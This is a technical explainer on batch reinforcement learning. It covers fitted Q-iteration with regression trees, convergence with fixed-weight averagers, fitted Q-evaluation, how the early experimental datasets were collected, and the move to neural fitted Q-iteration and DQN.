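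On the slippery floor, the correct value q of moving right from cell 2 satisfies q = 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 0.75q, which gives 70.6. Fitted Q-iteration approaches this number as its data grow. The direct search, with cell 3 held at its correct value of 100, minimises

0.8 · (q − 75)² + 0.2 · (q − 0.75q)²

and ends at 73.8, even with unlimited data. It moves cell 2 towards cell 3, because slipping matters less when the two cells have similar values. Removing this bias takes two independent next states for the same state and action. A simulator can supply them, but a log almost never does.

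### Trees as the regression method

Ernst and colleagues chose regression trees because they wanted a method that could fit functions of unknown shape. A tree sorts records by simple tests such as "is the position below 2.7?". Each answer leads to another test or to a *leaf*, which predicts the average target of the training records that reached it. A tree with one leaf per record does no averaging, while a tree with a few large leaves averages targets from dissimilar states.

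They compared five ways to build trees:

| Method | Number of trees | How it picks a test | Looks at the targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kd-tree | one | splits at the median of one input, taking the inputs in turn | no |
| CART | one | tries all tests and takes the one that most reduces the variance of the targets | yes |
| Tree bagging | many | as CART, but each tree gets a random resample of the records | yes |
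| Extremely randomized trees (Extra-Trees) | many | draws K inputs and a random cut-point for each, then takes the best of these K tests | yes |
| Totally randomized trees | many | draws one input and one cut-point at random | no |

Methods with many trees average their predictions. Ernst and colleagues used 50 trees.

Extra-Trees use random cut-points instead of searching for the best one. Geurts, Ernst and Wehenkel (2006), in *Extremely randomized trees*, explain that the "best" cut-point depends heavily on which records happen to be in the sample, and that this instability causes a large part of a single tree's error. Random cut-points make the individual trees worse but also more different from one another, so their errors cancel better in the average. On twelve ordinary regression datasets, Extra-Trees were significantly more accurate than a single pruned CART tree on ten and than tree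 bagging on four, and they were never significantly worse than either.

Totally randomized trees are the case K = 1, where each node has only one candidate test. They perform worse when some inputs are irrelevant, because they split on an irrelevant input as often as on a relevant one. With a larger K, the algorithm usually chooses a better test over a useless one.

Leaf size also matters. On the "Left or Right" problem, Ernst and colleagues recorded 2,010 transitions from 300 episodes of random actions. When they let Extra-Trees grow until the leaves matched every target exactly, the Q-function came out jagged because the trees had fitted the noise. They then set the minimum number of samples needed to split a node by testing different values on a third of the data. With this pruning, the mean squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation was 0.60 for Extra-Trees and 1.96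 for a single CART tree, though the resulting policies were about equally good. After ten rounds, the single tree's policy was to go right from positions above 2.7 and left from positions below it, where the right exit is at least four moves away unless noise shortens the trip.

Trees also make the maximum easier to compute when the action is continuous, such as the force on a brake. For a given state, a single tree's prediction takes only a few values as the action varies, so the learner needs to check just one action from each region. An ensemble has many more regions, so the search can become slow.

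### Why fixed weights make the rounds converge

A tree's prediction is a weighted average of the training targets. If a leaf holds five records, each of them has a weight of 1/5 for any state and action that lands in that leaf, and all other records have a weight of zero. An ensemble averages these weights over its trees. Nearest-neighbour methods and the kernel method of Ormoneit and Sen have the same form:

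Q_N(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s, a) · yᵢ

where the weights wᵢ(s, a) are non-negative and sum to one. Gordon called methods like these *averagers* and proved that fitted value iteration converges with them.

The convergence proof for fitted Q-iteration adds one step, for the regression, to the argument for the exact Bellman update. If one round is run from each of two Q-functions that differ by at most d anywhere, the two targets for each record differ by at most γd, as in the exact case. If both regressions use the same weights, their predictions at any point differ by the weighted average of the differences between their targets, which is also at most γd. A whole round is therefore a contraction, and repeated rounds converge to the same function from any starting guess. That function is usually not Q\*, since it depends on the batch and on how the weights average the records.

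The proof uses the non-negative weights only to show that the regression cannot enlarge a gap. Lizotte explains in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation* that a regression with fixed weights meets this requirement if their absolute values sum to at most one. Ordinary linear regression can break this condition. A straight line through the targets of cells 1 and 2 predicts 2y₂ − y₁ for cell 3. If y₂ rises by d and y₁ falls by d, the prediction rises by 3d. Multiplying by γ = 0.75 still leaves a gap of 2.25d, and with such weights the values can grow without limit.

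Both regressions must use the same weights. If the weights depend on the targets, two sets of targets can be averaged with different weights, and the difference between the results need not be an average of the record-by-record differences. Lizotte ran into this problem when he tried to make linear regression safe. He first limited the size of the weights but let the method choose them to suit the targets, and the result could still enlarge gaps. He then chose the weights from the inputs alone, which a learner needs to do only once per batch because the inputs are the same in every round.

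### Frozen trees and refitted trees

For trees, keeping the weights fixed means keeping the tests fixed. A Kd-tree does this automatically because its tests don't depend on the targets, so they are the same in every round. The tests in totally randomized trees don't depend on the targets either, but rebuilding the trees would draw new random tests. Ernst and colleagues therefore built these trees once, in round 1, and afterwards only recomputed the average target in each leaf. This guarantees convergence and saves the work of building new trees. *Approximated Multi-Agent Fitted Q Iteration* (2021), which extends the method to several controllers acting together, uses the same approach in its convergence proof.

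CART, tree bagging and Extra-Trees use the targets to choose their tests, so the trees change every round as the targets change. The values still stay bounded, because a leaf predicts an average of targets, and no target can be larger than B plus γ times the largest previous value. Starting from zero, the values therefore never exceed B + γB + γ²B + … = B/(1 − γ), which is 400 in the corridor.

But the values may never settle. Suppose that in the corridor each action gets its own CART tree with a single test, so that two of the three cells must share a prediction. From round 3 on, the fitted values are:

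| Round | Moving right from cells 1, 2, 3 | Moving left from cells 1, 2, 3 | Best action in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.63, 65.63, 100 | 41.41, 41.41, 65.63 | right |
| 4 | 49.22, 87.50, 87.50 | 50, 49.22, 49.22 | left |
| 5 | 65.63, 65.63, 100 | 43.75, 43.75, 65.63 | right |
| 6 | 49.22, 87.50, 87.50 | 50, 49.22, 49.22 | left |

In round 4, the targets for moving right from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 49.22, 75 and 100. The test that reduces the variance most groups cells 2 and 3, at 87.50. This makes the targets for cells 1 and 2 equal in round 5, so the best test groups those two and leaves cell 3 alone at 100. That brings back the targets of round 4, and the cycle repeats forever. The policy changes with it, so whether the walker in cell 1 goes in the correct direction depends on whether the user stopped after an odd or an even number of rounds.

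Freezing the tests ends the cycle. If the learner keeps the tests from round 1, the values of moving right approach 60, 60 and 100. If it keeps those from round 4, they approach 60, 80 and 80. Neither set matches the correct values of 56.25, 75 and 100, but both lead to the correct policy of going right in every cell.

This example is deliberately harsh, because a tree with two leaves is far too small for three cells. With 50 larger trees, the jumps mostly average out. Ernst and colleagues found in their experiments that the quality of the Extra-Trees policies varied only moderately from round to round, and even the worst of them did better than the policies from methods with guaranteed convergence. They suggested that anyone who needs a stable answer could let the trees adapt for some rounds and then freeze them.

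### Estimating the value of a given policy

Fitted Q-iteration looks for the best policy. Often the question is how good one particular policy would be, for example before a hospital or a factory tries it. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, answered it with a small change to the algorithm, which they called *fitted Q evaluation* (FQE). For a policy π, the target becomes

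yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · Q_{N−1}(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ))

Evaluating a fixed policy π changes only the regression target, which uses the Q-value of the action π would take in the next state instead of the maximum over actions. After the last round, Q_N(s, π(s)) estimates the return of π from state s.

LSPI uses the same target but needs linear features, whereas FQE works by repeated regression and accepts any regression method. The convergence proof for averagers also applies to FQE, and is slightly simpler because there are no maxima to compare.

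For the policy "always go left" in the corridor, the same six records give values of 50 from cell 1, 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 from cell 2 and 0.75 × 37.5 = 28.1 from cell 3. For "always go right", the values are 56.25, 75 and 100. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with a table can also correct the estimates from the frozen trees, which valued the middle cell at 60 or 80 although their policy earns 75 from there. The values from fitted Q-iteration estimate the optimal return, and the resulting policy may earn more or less than the estimate.

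Le and colleagues needed such estimates because they were learning policies under constraints, such as driving a racing car fast while staying in its lane and steering smoothly. Running a trained classifier on the data shows whether it meets a constraint, but a new driving policy would visit different states from those in the log, so the log does not directly show how often the policy would leave the lane. In each round of their method, fitted Q-iteration learns a policy that minimizes the driving cost plus a weighted penalty for each constraint, and FQE estimates that policy's cost and penalties separately. The method then raises the weight of any constraint that the policy violates.

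FQE is now a common way to compare candidate policies without running them. *DT²* (2026) builds simulators for choosing between policies. It trains a separate neural network with FQE for each candidate and uses the resulting ranking in place of the true one, which is unknown. Jiang and Xie describe FQE as the theoretical version of many popular methods, including those that train deep neural networks.

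Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) depends on the batch as much as fitted Q-iteration does. When the policy being evaluated, π, would take actions that are rare in the log, the targets rely on values the regression had little data to fit. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) notes that FQE can then fail even with linear functions. The paper proposes weighting each record by how often π would visit its state and action, divided by how often they appear in the batch.

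## What data did the early experiments learn from?

Ernst and colleagues allowed the transitions in a batch to be collected in any way. But every batch in their 2005 experiments came from a simulator, and in all but one of the designs below, the simulated controller chose its actions at random.

| Test | Where episodes started | Actions | Episodes | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or Right | random position | random | 300 | 2,010 |
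| Car on the Hill | at rest in the valley | random | 1,000 | 58,090 |
| Car on the Hill, any force | random position and speed | random | 50,000 of one step | 50,000 |
| Acrobot | random angle, at rest | random | 2,000 | 193,237 |
| Acrobot, in rounds | random angle, at rest | learned policy, 10% random | 2,000 | 154,345 |
| Bicycle, balancing | upright, random heading | random | 1,000 | 97,969 |
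| Bicycle, riding to a goal | upright, random heading | random | 1,000 | 97,241 |

The easiest problem was "Left or Right", the source of the corridor example. Every episode ran until the point left the line, so 300 of the 2,010 transitions had a reward. More data mainly made the estimated values more accurate. For Extra-Trees, the mean squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation fell from 1.29 with 720 transitions to 0.49 with 6,251.

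### Eighteen arrivals at the top of the hill

In "Car on the Hill", a car starts at rest in a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight out, so the car has to roll back and gather speed first. Every tenth of a second the controller chooses full acceleration or full deceleration. Reaching the top at a permitted speed earns a reward of 1, going too fast or running off the left edge earns −1, and every other step earns 0.

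Random actions got the car to the top in only 18 of 1,000 episodes, and the other 982 ended with a reward of −1. The learner therefore had 18 examples of success among 58,090 transitions.

Ernst and colleagues scored each policy by its average return from starting states spread evenly over all positions and speeds. The policy learned with tree bagging scored about 0.30, out of a best possible 0.36. It was optimal when starting from the bottom of the valley, so the shortfall came from other starting states.

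The problem has no randomness, so they could calculate the true Q-function and compare the fitted values with it. The fitted values were least accurate where the batch had few records, for example at the left edge with the car moving right at top speed. A car that starts in the valley cannot reach that state, because it would have to come from beyond the edge, where the episode ends, so more random episodes from the same starting point would not have filled this gap.

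With smaller batches the scores fell, and they fell much further for some methods than for others:

| Regression method | 1,000 episodes | 300 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-Trees | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Tree bagging | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Nearest neighbours (best number) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Single Kd-tree (best leaf size) | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Totally randomized trees | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
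| Single CART tree | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

The batch of 100 episodes contained only two arrivals at the top. Tree bagging trains each tree on a resample of the records, which leaves out any given record more than a third of the time. About one tree in seven would be trained on neither arrival, and only about 40% on both. Extra-Trees and totally randomized trees train every tree on the whole batch, so they always include these two important records.

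Coverage also depends on how many variables the regression uses. Ernst and colleagues added up to ten random numbers to the state, all unrelated to the car. The scores of tree bagging and Extra-Trees, which use the targets to choose their tests, hardly changed. Nearest neighbours got worse fastest. Two transitions with almost the same position and speed are far apart if ten irrelevant numbers differ, so the same 58,090 transitions covered the state space much more sparsely for that method.

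### Using the data once or many times

Ernst and colleagues measured how much fitted Q-iteration gains over an algorithm that doesn't store its data by running Q-learning on the same 1,000 hill episodes, using each transition once. Both algorithms represented the Q-function with grids of cells, each at its best grid size. Fitted Q-iteration scored 0.21 and Q-learning 0.04. With 10,000 episodes, Q-learning scored 0.23, or 0.27 with a grid that interpolates between its points. Both scores were still lower than that of fitted Q-iteration with tree bagging on 1,000 episodes.

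Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel deliberately handicapped Q-learning in their car-on-the-hill comparison by giving it only one pass over the batch, and they noted that it would do better with repeated passes. With a grid of constant cells, it would converge to the same Q-function as fitted Q-iteration if it went over the batch forever with suitably shrinking steps. Lagoudakis and Parr tested the effect of repeated passes on a pendulum that had to stay balanced for 3,000 steps. Q-learning balanced it for a few dozen steps after one pass over the samples, and for close to 3,000 after a hundred passes over samples from a few hundred episodes. Much of fitted Q-iteration's advantage on the hill therefore probably came from reusing the data, which any algorithm that stores its transitions can do.

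Fitted Q-iteration could also do worse than Q-learning in these comparisons when its values diverged to infinity, as they did with interpolating grids of certain sizes, such as 12 × 12.

### Drawing states directly from the simulator

For the version of the hill problem in which the force can take any value between full deceleration and full acceleration, Ernst and colleagues collected data differently. They drew 50,000 state-action pairs uniformly at random and simulated one step from each, so the car did not have to drive to any of these states. The learned policy chose among nine forces but came close to using only the two extremes. Its score was comparable to, though somewhat lower than, the scores from batches with only two actions.

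Uniform draws cover states that episodes starting in the valley miss, but only a simulator can put a car at any position with any speed. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration* (2016) uses the same design for the hill, on the grounds that a random policy is highly unlikely to earn any positive reward there. That is a little too pessimistic, since 18 of 1,000 random episodes did earn one, and those were enough for tree bagging to learn a good policy.

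### When random actions were not enough

The Acrobot is a two-link robot, like a gymnast on a bar, with a motor only at the joint between the links. The task is to swing it up until it is nearly upright. The reward is zero except close to that position.

Ernst and colleagues made two batches of 2,000 episodes, each at most 100 steps long. In one batch, all actions were random, and only 21 episodes reached the goal. They collected the other in 20 rounds of 100 episodes. After each round they refitted the Q-function to all the data so far, and in the next round the controller followed the new greedy policy 90% of the time and acted at random otherwise.

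| Regression method | Random actions | Collected in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-Trees | 0.0107 | 0.0447 |
| Totally randomized trees | 0.0071 | 0.0371 |
| Tree bagging | 0.0047 | 0.0417 |
| Single Kd-tree (best leaf size) | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Single CART tree | 0 | 0.0006 |

The batch collected in rounds had a fifth fewer transitions than the batch collected with random actions, but the ensembles scored four to nine times as high when trained on it. Ernst and colleagues attributed this to random actions giving very little information along the best trajectories. This was the only test in which they compared two ways of collecting data for the same problem, and the scores differed more between the two batches than between the best and worst ensembles on either batch.

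It also means that the learner influenced the data behind their best Acrobot result, so the batch was not fixed. Lange and colleagues later called this growing batch learning.

### Sixteen minutes of falling off a bicycle

The bicycle's state is harder to learn from, with seven variables, two of which the learner could not observe. Every hundredth of a second, the learner chose one of nine combinations of turning the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight. Each episode started with the bicycle upright and ended when it fell, after about one second under random actions. The batch for the balancing task contains about 16 minutes of riding.

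From this data, Extra-Trees produced a policy that kept the bicycle up for 500 seconds in all 90 test rides. As few as 300 episodes gave the same result. (The paper equates 300 episodes with about 10,000 transitions, which is inconsistent with the 97,969 transitions it gives for 1,000 episodes.) Policies learned with a single CART tree or Kd-tree had no successful rides.

Random data worked much better on the bicycle than on the Acrobot because a rider who acts at random passes through nearly upright states at the start of every episode. A good rider stays close to upright, so the batch has the most data on the states a good policy visits. On the Acrobot, random actions lead to states far from the goal. The random starting headings also helped on the bicycle, because they covered all directions and a one-second ride cannot turn very far.

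For the riding task, Ernst and colleagues added a small reward for turning the frame towards the right direction. The policy from Extra-Trees reached a goal 1 km away in all 90 rides, while none of the other tree methods succeeded with 1,000 episodes. This result was sensitive to the settings. With a turning reward ten times as large, the bicycle turned too sharply and soon fell, and lowering γ from 0.98 to 0.95 also made it crash. After 230 rounds all 90 rides succeeded, but after 240 rounds only 62 did, even though the policy's average return had gone up slightly.

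The experimenters discovered all of this by running the policies in the simulator. Someone with only a log from a real bicycle would have to choose the reward, the discount factor and the number of rounds without such tests, or run the policies on the bicycle and accept the crashes. The "best" leaf sizes and grid sizes in the other tests also came from running policies in simulation. The learner in these experiments had a fixed batch of transitions, but the experimenters could test its policies as often as they liked.

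### Robot soccer

*Batch Reinforcement Learning in a Complex Domain* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2007) applied fitted Q-iteration to a much messier simulator. In its task, Keepaway, three players try to keep a ball from two opponents on a small field. The player with the ball either holds it or passes to one of two teammates, based on 13 noisy distances and angles. An episode ends when an opponent gets the ball or it goes out of play. Players who choose at random keep the ball for about 4.8 seconds.

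They collected data in rounds of 50 episodes, each with 10 to 20 decisions, and after every round learned a new policy from all the data so far. They compared fitted Q-iteration with ordinary Q-learning and with *experience replay*, which repeats Q-learning's small corrections over stored transitions. Each algorithm used either a neural network or *tile coding*, which adds up the values of several overlapping grids. The table shows how many episodes they needed on average to reach a given holding time:

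| Method | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | Runs that reached 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, tile coding | 777 | 2,761 | 23 of 34 |
| Q-learning, neural network | 2,235 | 3,583 | 6 of 36 |
| Experience replay, tile coding | 132 | 297 | 16 of 36 |
| Experience replay, neural network | 157 | 263 | 30 of 37 |
| Fitted Q-iteration, tile coding | 248 | never | 0 of 39 |
| Fitted Q-iteration, neural network | 82 | 246 | 27 of 39 |

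Storing the data cut the number of episodes by about a factor of ten. This test was fairer than the one on the hill because it included a version of Q-learning that also reuses its data. That version did about as well as fitted Q-iteration with the neural network and better with tile coding. Reusing the data took more computing time, however. One update of fitted Q-iteration with a neural network on 400 episodes took roughly a day, so the batch methods stopped at 400 episodes, while Q-learning ran for 5,000.

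Kalyanakrishnan and Stone found that learning from all the data always worked best, although they had expected that dropping old transitions might help because the early policies were poor. They suggested that a policy takes fewer bad actions as it improves, so recent data contain little about what those actions lead to. Without such data, the Q-values of bad actions can rise above the value of the best one. The nearly random play at the beginning had tried all the actions, and including it kept those Q-values from rising too high.

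They also contrasted their results with the small problems of Lagoudakis and Parr, where a single random batch seemed to be enough. In Keepaway, data from improved policies helped a great deal. Random play was useful for showing what bad actions do, but on its own it would not have shown what happens in the situations that only good players reach.

### Was random data unrealistic?

In *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues wrote that early methods such as LSPI, fitted Q-iteration and its neural version made "unrealistic assumptions" about how people collect datasets, usually that actions were chosen uniformly at random. They work on industrial control, where logs come from turbines or heating systems in normal operation.

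Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) noted in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* that industrial operators seldom run a fully random policy. More often, their data comes from a safe but mediocre controller with limited randomness, and large parts of the state space are missing from it.

The criticism is mostly right as a description of the experiments. Lagoudakis and Parr advertised in 2001 that their bicycle controller learned from "completely random trials", and apart from the Acrobot rounds, all the batches in the table at the top of this section used random actions. If anything, the criticism omits the advantages of a simulator besides random actions. A simulator can also start the bicycle upright a thousand times, at any heading, and it lets the experimenters test each policy without consequences.

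Fitted Q-iteration does not assume random actions and can run on any set of transitions. Ernst and colleagues wanted to compare how much different regression methods could extract from a given set, and a batch with no information about good behaviour would have made all the methods look equally bad. They also counted learning from simulator-generated transitions as a use of batch learning, so simulated data was within the scope of their work. But their experiments did not test whether the algorithm would do well on any existing log.

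Random data also gave the method the coverage it needed. Fitted Q-iteration compares actions in each state, so it needs records of bad actions as well as good ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) explains that a fully random policy covers the actions very well, but only in the states it can reach, while a fully deterministic policy pairs each state with a single action, which makes it very hard to learn anything better. In a small problem, random actions reach nearly every state. On the four-state chain of Lagoudakis and Parr, one random batch of 50 samples visited the states 24%, 14%, 28% and 34% of the time. On a chain of 50 states, LSPI failed with 10,000 random samples and polynomial features but succeeded with the same number of samples and better features, so the data were not the problem.

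Newer work supports this defence. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a range of datasets from expert data to uniform exploratory data, and notes that most plain batch methods suit only the exploratory end. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues collected data by exploring without regard to the task and added the rewards afterwards. Ordinary algorithms trained on this data matched or beat specialised offline ones. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) recommends putting high coverage before high quality when collecting a dataset, particularly around the states the best policy is likely to visit.

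Random data seems to help because of its coverage rather than its randomness as such. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling, tests this by mixing 10% or 20% random choices into the decisions of standard scheduling rules. As the share of random choices rose, the batch covered more, and performance came closer to that achieved with purely random data.

Random actions give poor coverage in long problems. Suppose a corridor has 21 rooms, where one of two actions leads to the next room and the other leads back to the start. A random walker makes 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that every fixed policy for collecting data has this problem in the worst case. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes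 needed then grows like A to the power of S − 1 or H, whichever is smaller. The hill was easier than the worst case because many sequences of actions lead to the top.

Their result does not apply to someone who can draw state-action pairs directly, as Ernst and colleagues did with their 50,000 one-step episodes. If there is also a finite table of states, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. Random actions in a real plant and uniform draws from a simulator can both be called "random data", but for long problems they are very different requirements.

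The critics also relied on random data for a while. *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017), from the group that made the benchmark, trains its model of the system on random actions, and Swazinna and colleagues acknowledged that several later methods also assumed randomly collected data. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses data closer to the logs of a real plant. It collects the data with three controllers, one of them deliberately bad, and replaces 0% to 100% of their actions with random ones in steps of 20%. Each batch contains 100,000 transitions.

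Newer benchmarks moved away from random actions, but Xiao and colleagues found that the promising results on them almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they also called unrealistic.

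## How did neural networks change the method, and why did practitioners go back for more data?

In a regression tree, a record affects only the predictions in its own leaf, but a neural network computes every prediction from one shared set of weights, so a record can affect all of them. In *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (2005), Riedmiller wanted to use networks because shared weights let a learner apply what it learns in one region to similar ones. Those shared weights had also made Q-learning with networks slow and unreliable.

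A straight line gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose the line gives the value of running a machine as 1 at wear 0 and 0 at wear 1, and new evidence then indicates that the value at wear 1 is also 1. A single online correction with a step size of 0.5 raises the line's intercept and slope by 0.5 each. The line is now right at wear 1, but it gives 1.5 at wear 0, where nothing has changed. In a network the side effects are harder to predict. Riedmiller reported that learning by single corrections typically took tens of thousands of episodes, and he thought these side effects were the main reason.

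Riedmiller stored every transition and retrained the network on all of them at each update, so that fitting a new transition would not distort the values learned from old ones. For example, if the correct value is 1 at two points, a line fitted to both at once is flat at 1 and correct at both. Retraining this way constrains the values only in regions with stored transitions.

### The training loop

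Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ) uses costs instead of rewards, as control engineers do, so lower Q-values are better. The network takes a state and an action and returns one Q-value. Each round works as in ordinary fitted Q-iteration, except that the target is the cost plus γ times the smallest Q-value in the next state, and the regression consists of many training passes over the batch.

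A transition into a forbidden state, such as the end of a track, gets a fixed target of 1, the highest value the network can output.

Because the targets stay fixed during training, Riedmiller could use Rprop, a fast training method he had developed with Heinrich Braun. Rprop uses the error over the whole batch and needs little tuning.

He also stored only the state, the action and the next state, and computed the costs afterwards, so a designer can change the task without collecting new data. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, did this with a real cart that swings a pole upright and balances it. They reversed the costs, so that a hanging pole became the goal, and retrained on the old data. After 40 updates, and without any practice on the new task, the controller brought a swinging pole to rest within a few oscillations.

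NFQ needed little data. It learned to balance a simulated pole from episodes of random actions, which lasted about six steps before the pole fell. With 200 such episodes, or two minutes of experience, all 50 repetitions produced a controller that kept the pole up for the full 300 seconds in every test. Least-squares policy iteration had averaged 285 seconds on this task after 1,000 episodes. NFQ's networks had only two hidden layers of five neurons each.

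### Values that drift upwards

Balancing a pole requires avoiding failure. Bringing the cart to the middle of the track and holding it there is harder, because reaching the goal does not end the episode. As a result, no record has a target known in advance to be zero. In the lecture slides *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, Riedmiller reported that the values of all states then gradually rose until they were close to 1.

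In an example with two states, a goal and its neighbour, staying in the goal costs 0, moving there from the neighbour costs 0.01, and γ is 1, so the true values are 0 and 0.01. If the network blurs these values a little, so that each fitted value is 90% its own target and 10% the other's, the goal has a value of 0.001 instead of 0 after round 1. That becomes its next target, and the blur adds another 0.001 in every round. After a thousand rounds the goal's value has reached 1, the top of the network's range, where good and bad states look the same.

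Riedmiller had two fixes. The first, which he called "hint-to-goal", adds artificial training examples from the middle of the goal region with a target of 0. The 2005 paper already used it on two of its three tasks. The second, which he described in the slides, subtracts the lowest target in the batch from every target. In the example, this stops the drift by resetting the targets to 0 and 0.01 in every round.

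Both repairs show that the plain algorithm needed enough data from the goal region. Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller, in their 2012 survey chapter, attributed the drift to too few such examples. With hint-to-goal, the designer adds the missing examples by hand, using knowledge that the system can stay in a certain state at no cost. Subtracting the lowest target requires no such knowledge, but it is correct only if at least one recorded action has no future cost. If the batch never reached the goal, the subtraction would wrongly assign zero future cost to the least bad failure.

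Steege, Hartmann and colleagues (2010) also filled gaps in recorded data with artificial examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Neural Controllers for Dynamic Processes without Exploration*, they trained NFQ on the combined data to avoid expensive experiments on running processes.

By 2025, Lange and colleagues needed neither repair with a discount factor of γ = 0.98, as long as the costs guided the learner towards the goal or its early actions were very random. In the two-state example, that discount factor stops the drift at 0.05, so the goal's value is still wrong but stays far below the ceiling.

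### Growing the batch

Riedmiller trained on a batch collected with purely random actions only for balancing the pole. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and holding the cart at the centre, the learner started with no data and chose actions with its current Q-function. After each episode it added the new transitions to the batch and ran one round of NFQ on the whole batch. He recommended this approach wherever random actions cannot produce a reasonable set of experiences.

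The car task took an average of 71 episodes, or 2,777 steps, to learn a policy that reached the top from all 1,000 test positions. Holding the cart took 197 episodes, which would be about five minutes on a real system. The best controllers for the cart spent an average of 133 steps outside the target region, against 402 for a linear controller that Riedmiller had designed by hand. But he found them by testing the policies in simulation, and the learning times don't include the tests.

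This is growing batch learning, whereas pure batch learning uses only fixed data. The 2012 chapter also describes semi-batch methods, which base each update on several transitions but do not keep all the data.

Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller preferred the growing batch for practical problems because a random policy rarely reaches the states that matter, as Ernst and colleagues had seen with the Acrobot. In *Reinforcement learning in feedback control* (2011), Hafner and Riedmiller also started from an empty batch to make a steel ball float under an electromagnet. In the first 20 episodes the ball only bounced between its limits. The best controller came after 92 episodes, which would take about one minute in real time.

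Growing the batch does not guarantee that the learner finds the goal. Lange and colleagues tested this on the real cart with a cost that was the same everywhere outside the goal, so it did not guide the learner there. Four of five runs reached the upright position by chance, at around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210. The fifth did not reach it in 300 episodes and learned nothing useful. They then added one recorded episode from a good controller to the starting data, and both runs learned quickly. In their main experiment, where the cost fell as the pole approached upright, all five runs learned a good policy within 120 episodes.

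### Half an hour with a soccer robot

The growing batch was tested outside the simulator on a soccer robot. The robot had to dribble, turning towards a target direction while driving, without losing the ball. According to Riedmiller, the state had five variables, including the robot's speed, the angle to the target direction and whether it had the ball. Every 33 milliseconds the controller chose one of four pairs of target speeds. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01 unless the robot was within 5° of the target direction, and losing the ball carried a penalty of 1.

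Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller reported a run in which the robot collected 11 batches of 12 trials. After each batch, they ran ten iterations of NFQ on all the data collected so far. The robot was in use for about 30 minutes, and the whole process took about 90.

Riedmiller's slides describe another run on the same task with only two rounds of collection. The robot did 100 episodes with random actions, then 100 more episodes with the policy learned after 100 iterations of NFQ. The run also took about 30 minutes of robot time, but it needed about six hours of computing. His team used the resulting controller when it won the RoboCup world championship in 2007.

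Neither schedule would work for a learner that had to update its network between actions 33 milliseconds apart. With a batch, the team can train the network while the robot is idle, or take the data home and train it there. They still need the robot again afterwards, which is not always possible.

### Learning from camera images

A camera image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, far too many inputs for the networks of 2005. Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, compressed the images first. Their algorithm, Deep Fitted Q, trains an *auto-encoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In their experiment the middle layer had two neurons, so each 900-pixel image became two numbers, which fitted Q-iteration then used as the state.

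The images showed a small maze in which the learner moved in four directions towards a goal. Every few episodes, Lange and Riedmiller trained a new encoder, which reduced each image to two numbers, on all the images so far. A new encoder changes what the two numbers mean, so the old Q-function becomes useless. An online learner would have to start again, but a batch learner can re-encode its stored transitions and compute a new Q-function without taking another step in the maze.

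Within 500 episodes, or 3,795 steps, the best policy averaged within half a step of the optimum. When the maze was then displayed on a monitor and filmed with a video camera, the best policy did almost as well.

Coverage mattered for the encoder too. Lange and Riedmiller trained a classifier to identify which of 36 tiles the learner was on from the encoder's two numbers alone. With 3,100 evenly spread training images, the classifier was wrong 20% of the time. With 155 images, it was wrong 75% of the time. They cut this to 36% with *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, so that what the encoder learns about one position helps with the others. The maze was simple, however, and a single image doesn't show how fast something is moving. They suggested adding the previous image's two numbers to the state and reported promising first results with a slot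 car.

### From experience replay to the deep Q-network

Researchers had reused old transitions with neural networks before fitted Q-iteration existed. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin described *experience replay*, the repeated Q-learning on stored transitions that Kalyanakrishnan and Stone later tested in Keepaway. Riedmiller called fitted methods a special form of this technique, in which the learner performs value iteration on all the transitions it has seen. Replay in its original form computes each target from the current network, while fitted Q-iteration keeps the targets fixed for a whole regression.

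In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, including Riedmiller, used experience replay to train a convolutional network on seven Atari games. Their program, the *deep Q-network* (DQN), took raw pixels as input rather than a compressed state and used the same network design for every game. In 2015 they published a version that played 49 games and added a *target network*, a frozen copy of the main network that supplies the targets.

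With the target network, DQN is close to fitted Q-iteration:

| Fitted Q-iteration | Deep Q-network (2015) |
|---|---|
| Previous fit supplies the targets | Frozen copy of the network supplies the targets |
| Regression on the whole batch | 10,000 small corrections, each on 32 randomly drawn transitions |
| Next round starts | Program copies the current network into the frozen one |
| Fixed batch | Last million transitions, which change as the program plays |

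Between two updates of its target network, DQN draws 320,000 transitions, about a third of what a full buffer holds. Each regression is therefore only partial, and it continues from the current weights instead of starting from scratch. This makes DQN an incremental version of fitted Q-iteration, somewhere between the two extremes that Levine and colleagues described.

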